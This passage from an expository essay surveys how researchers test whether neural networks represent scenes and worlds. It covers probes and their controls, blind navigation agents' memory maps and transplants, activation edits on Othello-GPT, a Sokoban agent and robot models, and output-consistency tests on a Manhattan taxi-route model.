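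That is striking because the statement should be easy to accept, since it covers any possible model and lets respondents choose the sense of "understand". Two researchers could agree about everything a model does and still answer differently because they had different standards in mind. The sample also overrepresents the United States, where 58% of respondents were based, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Both surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to what either profession thinks now.

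Michael and colleagues also asked about models with access to images, sensors and motors, which are closer to GQN's arm. They asked separately whether text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language. This separation was sensible because a researcher can consistently believe both that a model might understand language and that no written test would show it.

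## Reading a scene out of an agent's memory

We can't ask a robot arm what it encodes, so researchers usually look for content in its activations with a probe, a small model they train to predict a chosen property. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that what a good prediction shows is less obvious than it seems.

### How to train and score a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a navigating agent's activations encode that it has just bumped into a wall. We let the trained agent make many journeys and save its activations, h, at every step. The simulator records which steps ended in a collision, so we can label each h with a 1 or a 0. Then we fit the probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

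$$p(\text{collision}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts only these to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The agent's own weights stay frozen, so the probe can't alter the states it is meant to reveal, which was a worry with MuZero's decoder. Finally, we run the probe on journeys it didn't train on, preferably in new buildings, and count how often it is right. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) proposes probes for monitoring robots while they work. It follows much the same steps with a robot that receives camera images, readings from its own body and a verbal instruction.

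A probe's accuracy means little by itself. If one step in ten ends in a collision, a probe that always predicts "no collision" is right 90% of the time.

### Why probes need controls

An untrained network with the same design as the agent's but random weights is a useful comparison. We feed it the same observations and train a new probe on its activations. Random weights don't necessarily erase the information in the input, and Belinkov reports that probes can decode a significant amount from such networks. Only the difference between the two probes' scores is therefore evidence of something the agent learned.

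Another danger is that the probe does the learning itself. Suppose that a delivery robot's data come from 50 corridors, and that in each corridor the door was nearly always in the same state. A probe could recognise the corridor and recall the answer, even if nothing in the activations encoded doors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this kind of memorising. For our robot, we would flip a coin once for each corridor, use the result as that corridor's label, and train the same kind of probe on these meaningless labels. The activations can't encode the coin flips, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which corridor got which label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

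$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

They tried this on ELMo, a language model, with probes for a word's part of speech. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a layer of 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% of the real labels right and 92.8% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Judged on the real labels alone, the two probes would have seemed equally informative. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely changed accuracy on the real labels but lowered it to 80.6% on the random ones. This is why many researchers limit how complex a probe can be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

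Random labels aren't a perfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on them drop substantially when the activations come from an untrained network, so the scores depend on the activations as well as on the probe. Random labels also catch only one kind of shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, a probe could have predicted success just from a state's position in the sequence. The study controlled for this by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position, and probes trained on the unshuffled labels still clearly beat those trained on the shuffled ones. Probes on robots need a similar check, because an arm tends to touch its target at about the same stage of every run, and a probe for contact might only be detecting how far the run has progressed.

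*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against keeping probes simple. It objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. As Belinkov explains, it favours the most complex probe because that gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but is much less useful.

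This seems right for scenes too. A powerful enough probe could find a door in the raw camera pixels, so its success on the activations wouldn't show what the network had achieved. A simple probe shows roughly what later parts of the network could use without much further processing, which is closer to what matters if we are asking what the activations mean to the system. Hewitt and colleagues suggest training one probe on a baseline, such as the network's input, and another on the baseline and the activations together. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the activations make available beyond the baseline.

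### Agents that feel their way through houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent would build a map in its memory just from learning to find its way. An agent with a camera can navigate by landmarks, so they removed the camera and every other sense except the agent's sense of its own motion.

The agent is a simulated cylinder, 1.5 metres tall, in a digital copy of a real house. It receives its position and heading relative to where it started, and the coordinates of its goal. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. In training it earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimetres of it. Its network was designed with no map-like component, but it is recurrent, so it passes numbers from each step to the next. These 3,072 numbers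 are the agent's memory, and they contain only what it has gathered on the current journey.

After training in 483 scenes for about two billion steps, the agents reached 95.1% of their goals in houses they had never been in. An earlier agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger dataset, had reached 94.0%. The blind agents took longer routes, as one would expect. Wijmans and colleagues measure this with a standard score for path efficiency, called SPL:

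$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(l_i, d_i)}$$

For each of N journeys, d is the length of the shortest route, l is the length of the route the agent took, and S is 1 if it arrived and 0 if it didn't. The blind agents scored 62.9% and the sighted one 83.0%. For comparison, the team programmed a simple "bug" that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Even when it was given the shorter direction around each wall, the bug scored only 46%.

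The blind agents depend heavily on their memory. When the team limited it to the latest step, the agents almost never reached their goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. These results don't show what the memory contains.

The agents mostly follow walls, although their reward favours speed. They have no collision sensor, so they can detect a wall only when they try to move forward and travel less far than usual. A linear probe on the memory identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy. Of the 3,072 numbers in the memory, the ten that mattered most to the probe were enough for 96% accuracy. Plotted in two dimensions, the values of these ten formed four clusters, for collisions, successful forward moves and two kinds of turn.

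Wijmans and colleagues compare the 98% with the 50% expected from random guessing. An untrained network would have been a stricter comparison, because the agent's inputs already carry the information needed to work out a collision. Still, a weighted sum of ten numbers is so simple that the probe can hardly be detecting collisions itself. An agent that follows walls also has an obvious need to detect them.

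### Drawing the floor plan

The team next trained a decoder to draw a map of the house using only the agent's memory at the end of a journey. The decoder marks each square of a grid as open floor or not, within 2.5 metres of places the agent visited. The score is the area marked as floor on both the drawn map and the true one, divided by the area marked as floor on at least one of them. It averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network taken along the same paths. If the drawn and true maps had equal amounts of floor, a score of 32.5% would mean that about half of the drawn floor was in the right place.

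This decoder is a deep network trained on many houses, so it is much more powerful than the collision probe and may well have learned what houses are usually like. When an agent had travelled close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, even though the agent had never touched that wall. The corridor might have been in the agent's memory, or the decoder might have added it. (GQN's decoded maze views raise the same doubt.) Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the memory is necessary for such predictions but not sufficient. The comparison with the untrained network shows that learning to navigate put a good deal of the layout into the memory in a form the decoder could use, but it doesn't show how much of any particular map was in the memory.

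The team uses "map" to mean a spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. A stricter definition from animal research requires that an animal can reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it is starting. The team does not claim that its agents can do this.

### Transplanting a memory

To find out how useful the memory was to a machine, Wijmans and colleagues gave it to another agent. They took the idea from a 1970s experiment in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee collected the food by shorter routes instead of retracing the person's steps.

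In their version, a blind agent travels from a start to a goal. The team then copies its final memory into a second blind agent and sends that agent from the same start to the same goal. The second agent has the same sensors and network design but its own weights, which were trained on such journeys with transplanted memories. The test houses are new to both agents, so any information the second agent has about a house when it sets off must come from the first agent's memory.

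The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. It rarely followed walls and skipped most of the first agent's detours. It also crossed floor the first agent had never crossed, for instance by going diagonally through a room instead of around its sides. The memory was just as useful for returning from the goal to the start.

The controls point to a smaller effect but make the result easier to trust. Some second agents received an empty memory, and others received the memory of an untrained network that the team had led along the first agent's path. The two groups performed about equally well, and both were about 13 points less efficient than agents with the real memory. They still scored roughly 72%, well above the first agent's 62.9%. Part of this difference exists because the second agents never attempt the 5% of journeys on which the first agent failed.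 Without those journeys, the first agent would score about 66%. Whatever explains the rest, 13 points is a better estimate of what the memory contributes than the 22 points between 62.9% and 85.0%.

This experiment bears on whether a state can have meaning for a system without anyone interpreting it. The second agent used the 3,072 numbers to get around a particular house, although no person read them and it had no labels for what any of them stood for. On a theory like Millikan's, the second agent is a consumer of the memory, and it succeeds in the normal way only if the memory is accurate about where the walls are. Fenoglio could still object that people set the standard of success, but it is hard to argue that the numbers had nothing to do with the house until someone decoded them.

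It is less clear what the transplant shows about the first agent. The second agent had to learn to use the memory, so it is in a sense another probe, and a powerful one. The team copied the memory after the first agent had arrived, when that agent no longer needed a shortcut. The information about shortcuts might therefore be what Cummins and colleagues call unexploited content, which a state has before its own system uses it. The tests with a limited memory show that the first agent needed its memory to get round obstacles. Harding's use criterion would also require that it used the same information as the second agent, which those tests don't establish.

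### Forgotten detours and agents that see

In another test, the team trained decoders to predict an agent's earlier positions from its memory. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was one metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory of an unrelated journey. The errors were larger for detours, such as going into a dead end and coming back out. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that agents forget detours and keep what is relevant to reaching the goal.

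That would fit Kim's view that a good state discards what its task doesn't need. A poor score can't prove that the information is gone, since the memory might hold detours in a form the decoder couldn't read. The second agents did leave out detours, as we would expect if the memory had dropped them, but their training also rewarded short routes, so this isn't independent confirmation.

The findings did not clearly extend to agents that can see. The team repeated the floor-plan test with an agent that had a depth camera. Maps from its memory scored slightly worse than maps from an untrained network on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on balanced accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%), which gives equal weight to squares with and without floor. Wijmans and colleagues don't consider this convincing evidence either way. They couldn't try the transplant, because sighted agents already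 travel so efficiently that a second agent would have little room to improve.

They suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. A camera lets an agent see openings as it moves, so it may have less to remember. The agent might also store something sparser than a floor plan, such as a record of which rooms connect. Since most real robots have cameras, we can't assume that their memories contain maps like the blind agents' maps.

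### Agents and robots since 2025

In most of the more recent studies, researchers could decode spatial facts from agents, including agents that see. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained an agent that sees only a 3-by-3 patch of a 10-by-10 maze. It reached the goal in 96% of new mazes. They found directions in its memory that correlated with the shapes of its paths, and the first ten correlations were all above 0.8. The method looks for the best-matching directions, so high correlations are easier to get than they might seem. But when the researchers disturbed those directions, the agent's paths became twice as long and its success rate halved, an effect that decoding alone couldn't have shown.

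*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined MolmoBot, a robot model in which one network reads an instruction and camera images and another generates the movements. The first network receives no joint readings, so it must infer the gripper's position from the images. In houses the probes had not been trained on, linear probes accounted for 92% of the variation in the gripper's position and 75% in the target object's. Probes also recovered the gripper's position from MolmoBot and two other models on recordings of real robots.

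A probe detected with 91.3% accuracy whether the gripper was touching the object. It might have been tracking only elapsed time, but the study tested this possibility well. The researchers moved the object in the simulator so that contact came too early or ended in the middle of a grasp, and the same probe still performed well above chance.

These results are compatible with the mixed findings on sighted navigators. The MolmoBot probes tested for objects that were mostly in front of the camera, whereas Wijmans and colleagues tried to recover a map of everywhere the agent had been. Finding an object's position in a network that is receiving images of it is also less impressive than finding it in the memory of an agent that could never see.

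### When a probe fails, and when it succeeds too easily

A probe can find only what researchers think to look for. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) set up probes for 224 facts about objects, such as whether one is behind another or whether a container is open, and for 12 facts about the robot's actions. People have words for all of these facts, so such probes could miss the alien contents that Coelho Mollo and Millière think AI systems may have.

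*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied simulated agents that forage for food. Linear probes could decode an agent's position relative to a fixed origin up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, but probes for distances measured from the agent itself did no better than chance. Researchers who had tried only the second kind of probe might have concluded that these agents had no spatial memory.

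We can choose a sensible category to probe for and still be wrong about how the agent encodes it. MolmoBot encodes the distance between its gripper and its target along two nearly separate directions, a coarse one for approaching and a fine one for grasping within about 15 centimetres. We would naturally train one probe for the whole range, but it does worse than one probe for each part. A disappointing score from the single probe would have shown only that we were wrong to look for a single distance scale.

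The opposite mistake is to trust a probe that finds something the agent hardly uses. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot models that take verbal instructions. The researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, which was visible and within reach. In simulation, the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. When asked for the barbecue sauce instead of the tomato sauce, one model picked up the tomato sauce. Two of the models also controlled real robots, with similar results. Yet linear probes trained on these two models' activations identified the requested object almost perfectly.

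The instruction had some effect, since replacing it with a random sentence made the robots less successful at their usual tasks. But the object a robot picked up rarely depended on which one was requested, even though the requested object was easy to identify from the activations.

The probes read the activations for the words of the instruction, which already name the object, so the network only had to preserve that name for the probes to score almost perfectly. Finding "barbecue sauce" there doesn't show that the robot has connected the phrase with the bottle on the table. Jiang and colleagues examined this connection separately, by measuring which parts of the image the model weighted most heavily when it processed the object's name. In the sauce example, the model still gave the most weight to the part showing the tomato sauce.

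## Changing the representation and watching the behaviour

A probe could easily identify the barbecue sauce from the activations of the robots that picked up the tomato sauce. To find out whether a system uses the information a probe can read, researchers change the activations and watch what the system does. They call the change an intervention or an edit.

If the delivery robot's door unit represents a closed door, forcing it to fire at an open door should make the robot take the detour, even if we change nothing else, including the camera image. The detour counts as evidence because it would be the right behaviour if the door were really closed. Spinning in circles would not, because almost any damage to a network will change the robot's behaviour. Jin and Jia disturbed activations in their agent's memory and showed that the agent needed them, but not what they stood for.

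An edit therefore needs comparisons. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) asks that the edit's effect be distinguishable from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target. The edit should also leave unrelated information unchanged. GQN's scene algebra was an early, informal example in which changing the vector turned a red sphere into a cylinder without changing its colour.

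### A network trained on lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can flip many times, so the move that filled a square is not enough to determine the square's current colour.

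Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello, using only lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares start full). It was not given the rules, a picture of the board, or even the fact that C4 is next to B4.

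After training, the move Othello-GPT rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

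Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the probe might still have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from a record of the moves. The probe's poor result on the untrained network makes this less likely, and editing the activations is a more direct test.

To flip a disc on E6 from white to black, say, Li and colleagues adjusted the activation vector x in small steps until the probe reported the new board:

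$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the board with E6 flipped, L measures the mismatch between them, and α is the size of each step. The procedure adjusts the activations to reduce this mismatch, whereas training a probe adjusts the probe itself. Changing one layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers also take in information from earlier moves, and that information still fits the old board. The best results came from repeating the edit in the last five layers.

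Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. If the new board allows N moves, the errors are the illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves, plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the new board before the edit and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game could reach, and average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Mere damage to the network seems unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular board, let alone an unreachable one.

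Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned very similar board features. This similarity suggests the encoding isn't a quirk of one network, but it isn't evidence that any network uses the encoding.

### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this conclusion depended on the choice of labels. A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly when the labels distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, but at most 75.0% when they distinguished black from white.

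The network predicts Black's moves and White's moves in turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move require only knowing which discs are yours and which are the opponent's. The rule "trap their disc between two of mine" covers both players, but stating it by colour would take two rules.

An invented example with a single unit shows how a probe for colour can miss this. The unit is +1 when the disc on some occupied square is "mine" and −1 when it is "theirs", and Black is to move half the time, whatever the disc's colour.

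| Player to move | Disc on the square | Whose disc | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Theirs | −1 |
| White | Black | Theirs | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

When the disc is black, the unit reads +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and the same is true when it is white. To put this in symbols, write C for the disc's colour and T for the player to move, with +1 for black and −1 for white in both cases. The unit is then R = C × T, and since C² is always 1,

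$$E[R \cdot C] = E[C^2\,T] = E[T] = 0$$

The average of R is zero as well, so its correlation with colour is exactly zero, while its correlation with ownership is 1. Someone who tested only for colour would conclude that the unit had nothing to do with the disc. Giving a linear probe the turn T as well wouldn't help, because it can only add R and T, and recovering the colour requires multiplying them. A probe with a hidden layer can do something close to multiplication, which is presumably why Li and colleagues needed one. (The linear probes for colour still beat chance on the real network, partly because whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is.)

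The right labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activations. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the earlier method, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with 2.73 with no edit.

The edits alone don't show whether the network represents discs by ownership or by colour. On any given turn, changing a disc's colour also changes whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so both descriptions predict the same new moves, and both kinds of edit worked. The evidence for ownership is that the same direction works on both players' turns, and that some components of the network respond only to moves by the player about to move, or only to the opponent's.

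Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", and give an example where the best description is even less clear. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two bodies. We could call that a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. With Othello, researchers were lucky that the better category was one people ordinarily use, and that somebody thought to try it.

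They also found that the board doesn't fully explain the network's moves. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read a correct board, perhaps because it has simpler rules for a nearly full board. Editing the board in the second half of games still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network seems to use more than one method at once. A successful edit therefore shows that a state contributes to behaviour, but doesn't rule out other contributions.

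### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Othello-GPT only lists moves, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes edits to an agent that acts. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Unlike MuZero, the agent has no component built for predicting the future, and Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

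The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The researchers used linear probes to predict two facts about each square from these numbers: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if ever. Each single-square probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, yet these probes were far more accurate than similar ones given the board itself. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before starting, as if it were using the time to improve a plan.

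To test whether the agent follows the plan, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route, and counted the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. As a control, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar size.

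| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, perhaps because disturbing the squares of the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Their results also varied enormously between vectors. The best evidence therefore comes from the box edits in the third layer, where random vectors almost never produced the long route. After the probe edits, the routes that the probes could decode also changed, so the agent seems to have formed a new plan and not just happened to take a different path.

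These states are about what the agent will do, which makes them an odd kind of scene representation. They depend on the scene, since the routes go around walls. But writing "the box goes right" into the network made the agent push the box right, which is what should happen if the state is a plan or a command rather than a representation of how things already are.

### Editing a robot's estimate of its own wrist

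*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* found such a difference in MolmoBot. The researchers edited the activations that encode the robot's wrist angle so that they represented an angle 20 or 40 degrees from the true one. If those activations were a command, the wrist should turn by that amount. If they were an estimate of the wrist's current position, the robot should turn it in the opposite direction to correct an error that didn't exist.

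A single edit turned the wrist the opposite way by about a third of a degree for each degree written in. When the researchers repeated the edit every time the network chose its movements, the wrist ended up off by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle. They call states like the wrist angle beliefs, in contrast to actions such as the command to open or close the gripper. To edit the gripper command, they worked backwards from the output, searching for a change in the activations that would flip the command without affecting the arm's joints. This edit changed the command directly, so there was nothing to compensate for.

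Philosophers make a similar distinction between states that should fit the world and states that the world should come to fit, although "belief" is a strong word for a joint angle. Yetman's four conditions apply only to the first kind. Probing can't distinguish the two, because the wrist angle and the gripper command are both easy to decode. The wrist edit also comes close to producing a misrepresentation on demand, because while it lasts, the robot does what would make sense if its wrist were somewhere else.

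*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports that in two robot policies, MolmoBot and π0.5, the module that generates movements reads the target's location from only one to three layers of the network that processes images and language. Cutting MolmoBot's other links between the two modules reduced computation by a third and left its success rate about the same. The edits to the representation covered only 13 pairs of objects in two positions, just before the robot starts to move, so grasping may work differently.

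### Objections to editing activations

An edit may put a network into a state that no input could produce, and we might learn little from its behaviour there about how it normally works. *RolloutFaith* (2026), a study of edits to visual world models, notes that combining an edited part of a state with an unedited part can have effects just because the two don't belong together. Random edits of the same size help to estimate this effect, but they can't show that the edited part represents only one thing.

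The best reply is that the results are specific. An edited Othello-GPT produces nearly all the legal moves of the new board and almost no illegal ones, and the edited wrist turns by a predictable amount in the direction needed to compensate. A network in a meaningless state could do this once by luck, but not a thousand times. This reply is much weaker when an edit only makes a robot slow down or a model change its answer.

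The more technical objection is that an edit can have exactly the predicted effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first unit copies the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but always stays at zero. Only the third copies the input to the output.

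With an input of 1, the three units have the values (1, 0, 1). With an input of 3, they have the values (3, 0, 3). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network encodes its input in the sum of the first two units, which always equals the input. To edit that sum, the researcher takes the state for 1 and adds 1 to each of the two units, which raises the sum to 3 and gives (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as it would be for an input of 3. The edit appears to succeed completely, but it changed the output only by activating the second unit, which is 0 for every real input.

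Copying both units whole from the other state gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, which shows that the earlier result was misleading. The same comparison works in real networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which editing along one direction in a language model cut its preference for one answer over another by 46.7%, while replacing the whole layer's activations raised it by 8%. Researchers can also remove the part of an edit that affects nothing downstream and check whether the rest still changes the output, or check whether the part that changes the output ever varies in normal use.

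*Whose Effect Is It?* reports a reply from Wu and colleagues that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. They are right that a mismatch with the whole layer doesn't prove an illusion, since a direction that the original critics accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state. But an effect that depends on a pathway the network never uses can't show what the network uses, though it may show something about what the network could do.

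The Othello-GPT evidence holds up fairly well against this objection, because a different editing method also works. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a network to map a board to activations, the reverse of a probe, and used its output to overwrite the model's whole state at one layer. The network learns which activations normally go with a given board, so it is unlikely to activate a unit that is always silent. On standard Othello, this method worked about as well as the probe-based edits, and both worked best at the same middle layers.

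### When an edit fails

Brodjian and colleagues also changed the rules of Othello. In one version, discs never flip, and every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order. A linear probe decodes this board perfectly, even from an untrained network, because each square always has the same colour, but every edit fails. The network apparently doesn't keep track of colour, which this version doesn't require.

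An edit may also fail because the method is at fault. In another version without flips, legal moves do depend on colour. The inverse map failed there when the researchers used one map for the whole game, but succeeded when they fitted it to a single point in the game.

In Brodjian and colleagues' visual world, Rayworld, two discs drift across a flat space. The network receives only a row of 128 brightness values, one for each ray that leaves the observer, and learns to predict the next row. A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities well. When the researchers edited the activations along the probe's directions to move a disc, the probe read exactly the new position, but the prediction error fell by only about 4%. Editing with the inverse map cut the error by about two thirds. The researchers think the inverse map succeeded by writing in a rough version of the next image,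 and that the network may never form a single state for where the discs are.

They changed this by showing each frame from a new viewpoint during training and making the network fix its state before it learned which viewpoint came next. In a version with eight rays, one probe-based edit improved from +0.21 to +0.55 and the other from −0.07 to +0.42, on a scale where −1 matches the original scene and +1 the edited one. GQN's training has the same feature, so the Rayworld result is some reason to expect that GQN's vector encodes the room in a form that edits can change, and that a model trained only to continue a video from a fixed camera might not.

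### What a successful edit establishes

A well-controlled edit shows that the system uses a state in roughly the way its supposed content predicts. Harding's criterion of use and Yetman's conditions on exploitability and role require this evidence, which decoding can't provide. The edit also counts against the idea that the content exists only in the probe. People use labels to find the direction, but once they add it to the activations, the network's later layers turn it into legal moves or wrist rotation without the labels.

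Editing a state doesn't settle what the state is about. The results of the Othello edits are consistent with the state representing either a disc's colour or which player owns it. Similarly, an edit to the delivery robot's unit would be consistent with the unit representing either "the door is closed" or "the way is blocked". On theories that tie content to history, an edit can't even settle whether the state has content, as the case of the lucky network shows.

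Passing this test isn't enough for understanding either. If we bend the metal strip in a thermostat by hand, the heating comes on as though the room had gone cold. The strip passes the test, but few people would say that the thermostat understands temperature. For anyone who thinks that understanding requires a conscious grasp of meaning, none of these experiments provides evidence either way.

Edits are more useful if understanding is a cluster of abilities, as Sloman thinks, because they can measure how much of a system's behaviour depends on one state. Li and colleagues edited the represented board one square at a time and recorded how much each square affected the network's chosen move. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as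 they do for an expert player. Both networks encode the board, but the second seems to use it for more than finding legal moves.

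## Testing whether the system's implied world holds together

Probes and edits both need access to a network's activations. Researchers can also test a network using only its outputs, by checking whether they could all be true of one world. Suppose a program gives good directions for thousands of trips across a city. If its directions for one trip imply that a street runs north, and its directions for another imply that the same street runs east, the program isn't using a consistent map, regardless of what a probe finds in its activations.

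### Accurate predictions without a map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that a system can predict almost perfectly without any model of the world. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A move is legal if the chosen column has room. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, names a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

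We need longer sequences of moves to catch this program. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, implies that for any two different positions, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. If two positions differ only in that column 3 has ten free places in the first and eleven in the second, dropping eleven discs into column 3 is legal only in the second, and no shorter sequence distinguishes them. A model that predicts nearly perfectly may have recovered almost none of the game, even though perfect prediction in every position would mean it had recovered all of it.

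Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this. In the compression test, they take two histories that lead to the same state and check that the model allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, they take histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states. B is the set of shortest sequences that are legal from the first state but not the second, and L(s) is the set of sequences that the model allows after history s. The main distinction score is

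$$\frac{|B \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

which is the share of the true differences between the states that the model respects. The random player allows everything everywhere, so it scores zero.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to taxi routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a line of text with the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Another learned from shortest routes computed after street lengths were randomly varied, as traffic might vary them. A third learned from 91 million random walks through the streets.

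Given new pairs of start and destination, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest. The team then forced detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
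|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied lengths | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The compression scores are the most damaging result. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can take the same routes onward, even if they arrived by different streets. Yet the network trained on shortest routes allowed the same continuations for such pairs only about one time in ten. The network trained on random walks did so only half the time, even though a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from it almost perfectly.

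The low distinction scores are easier to excuse than the compression scores. A network that had learned shortest routes perfectly would reject a legal turn that led away from the destination, because no such turn occurs in its data, and this would lower its distinction score. The same network would pass the compression test, because the shortest way on from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. Detours also produce histories unlike anything in the shortest-route data, so unfamiliarity may explain some of those failures. They still matter, because a map is useful largely for finding another way when a road is closed.

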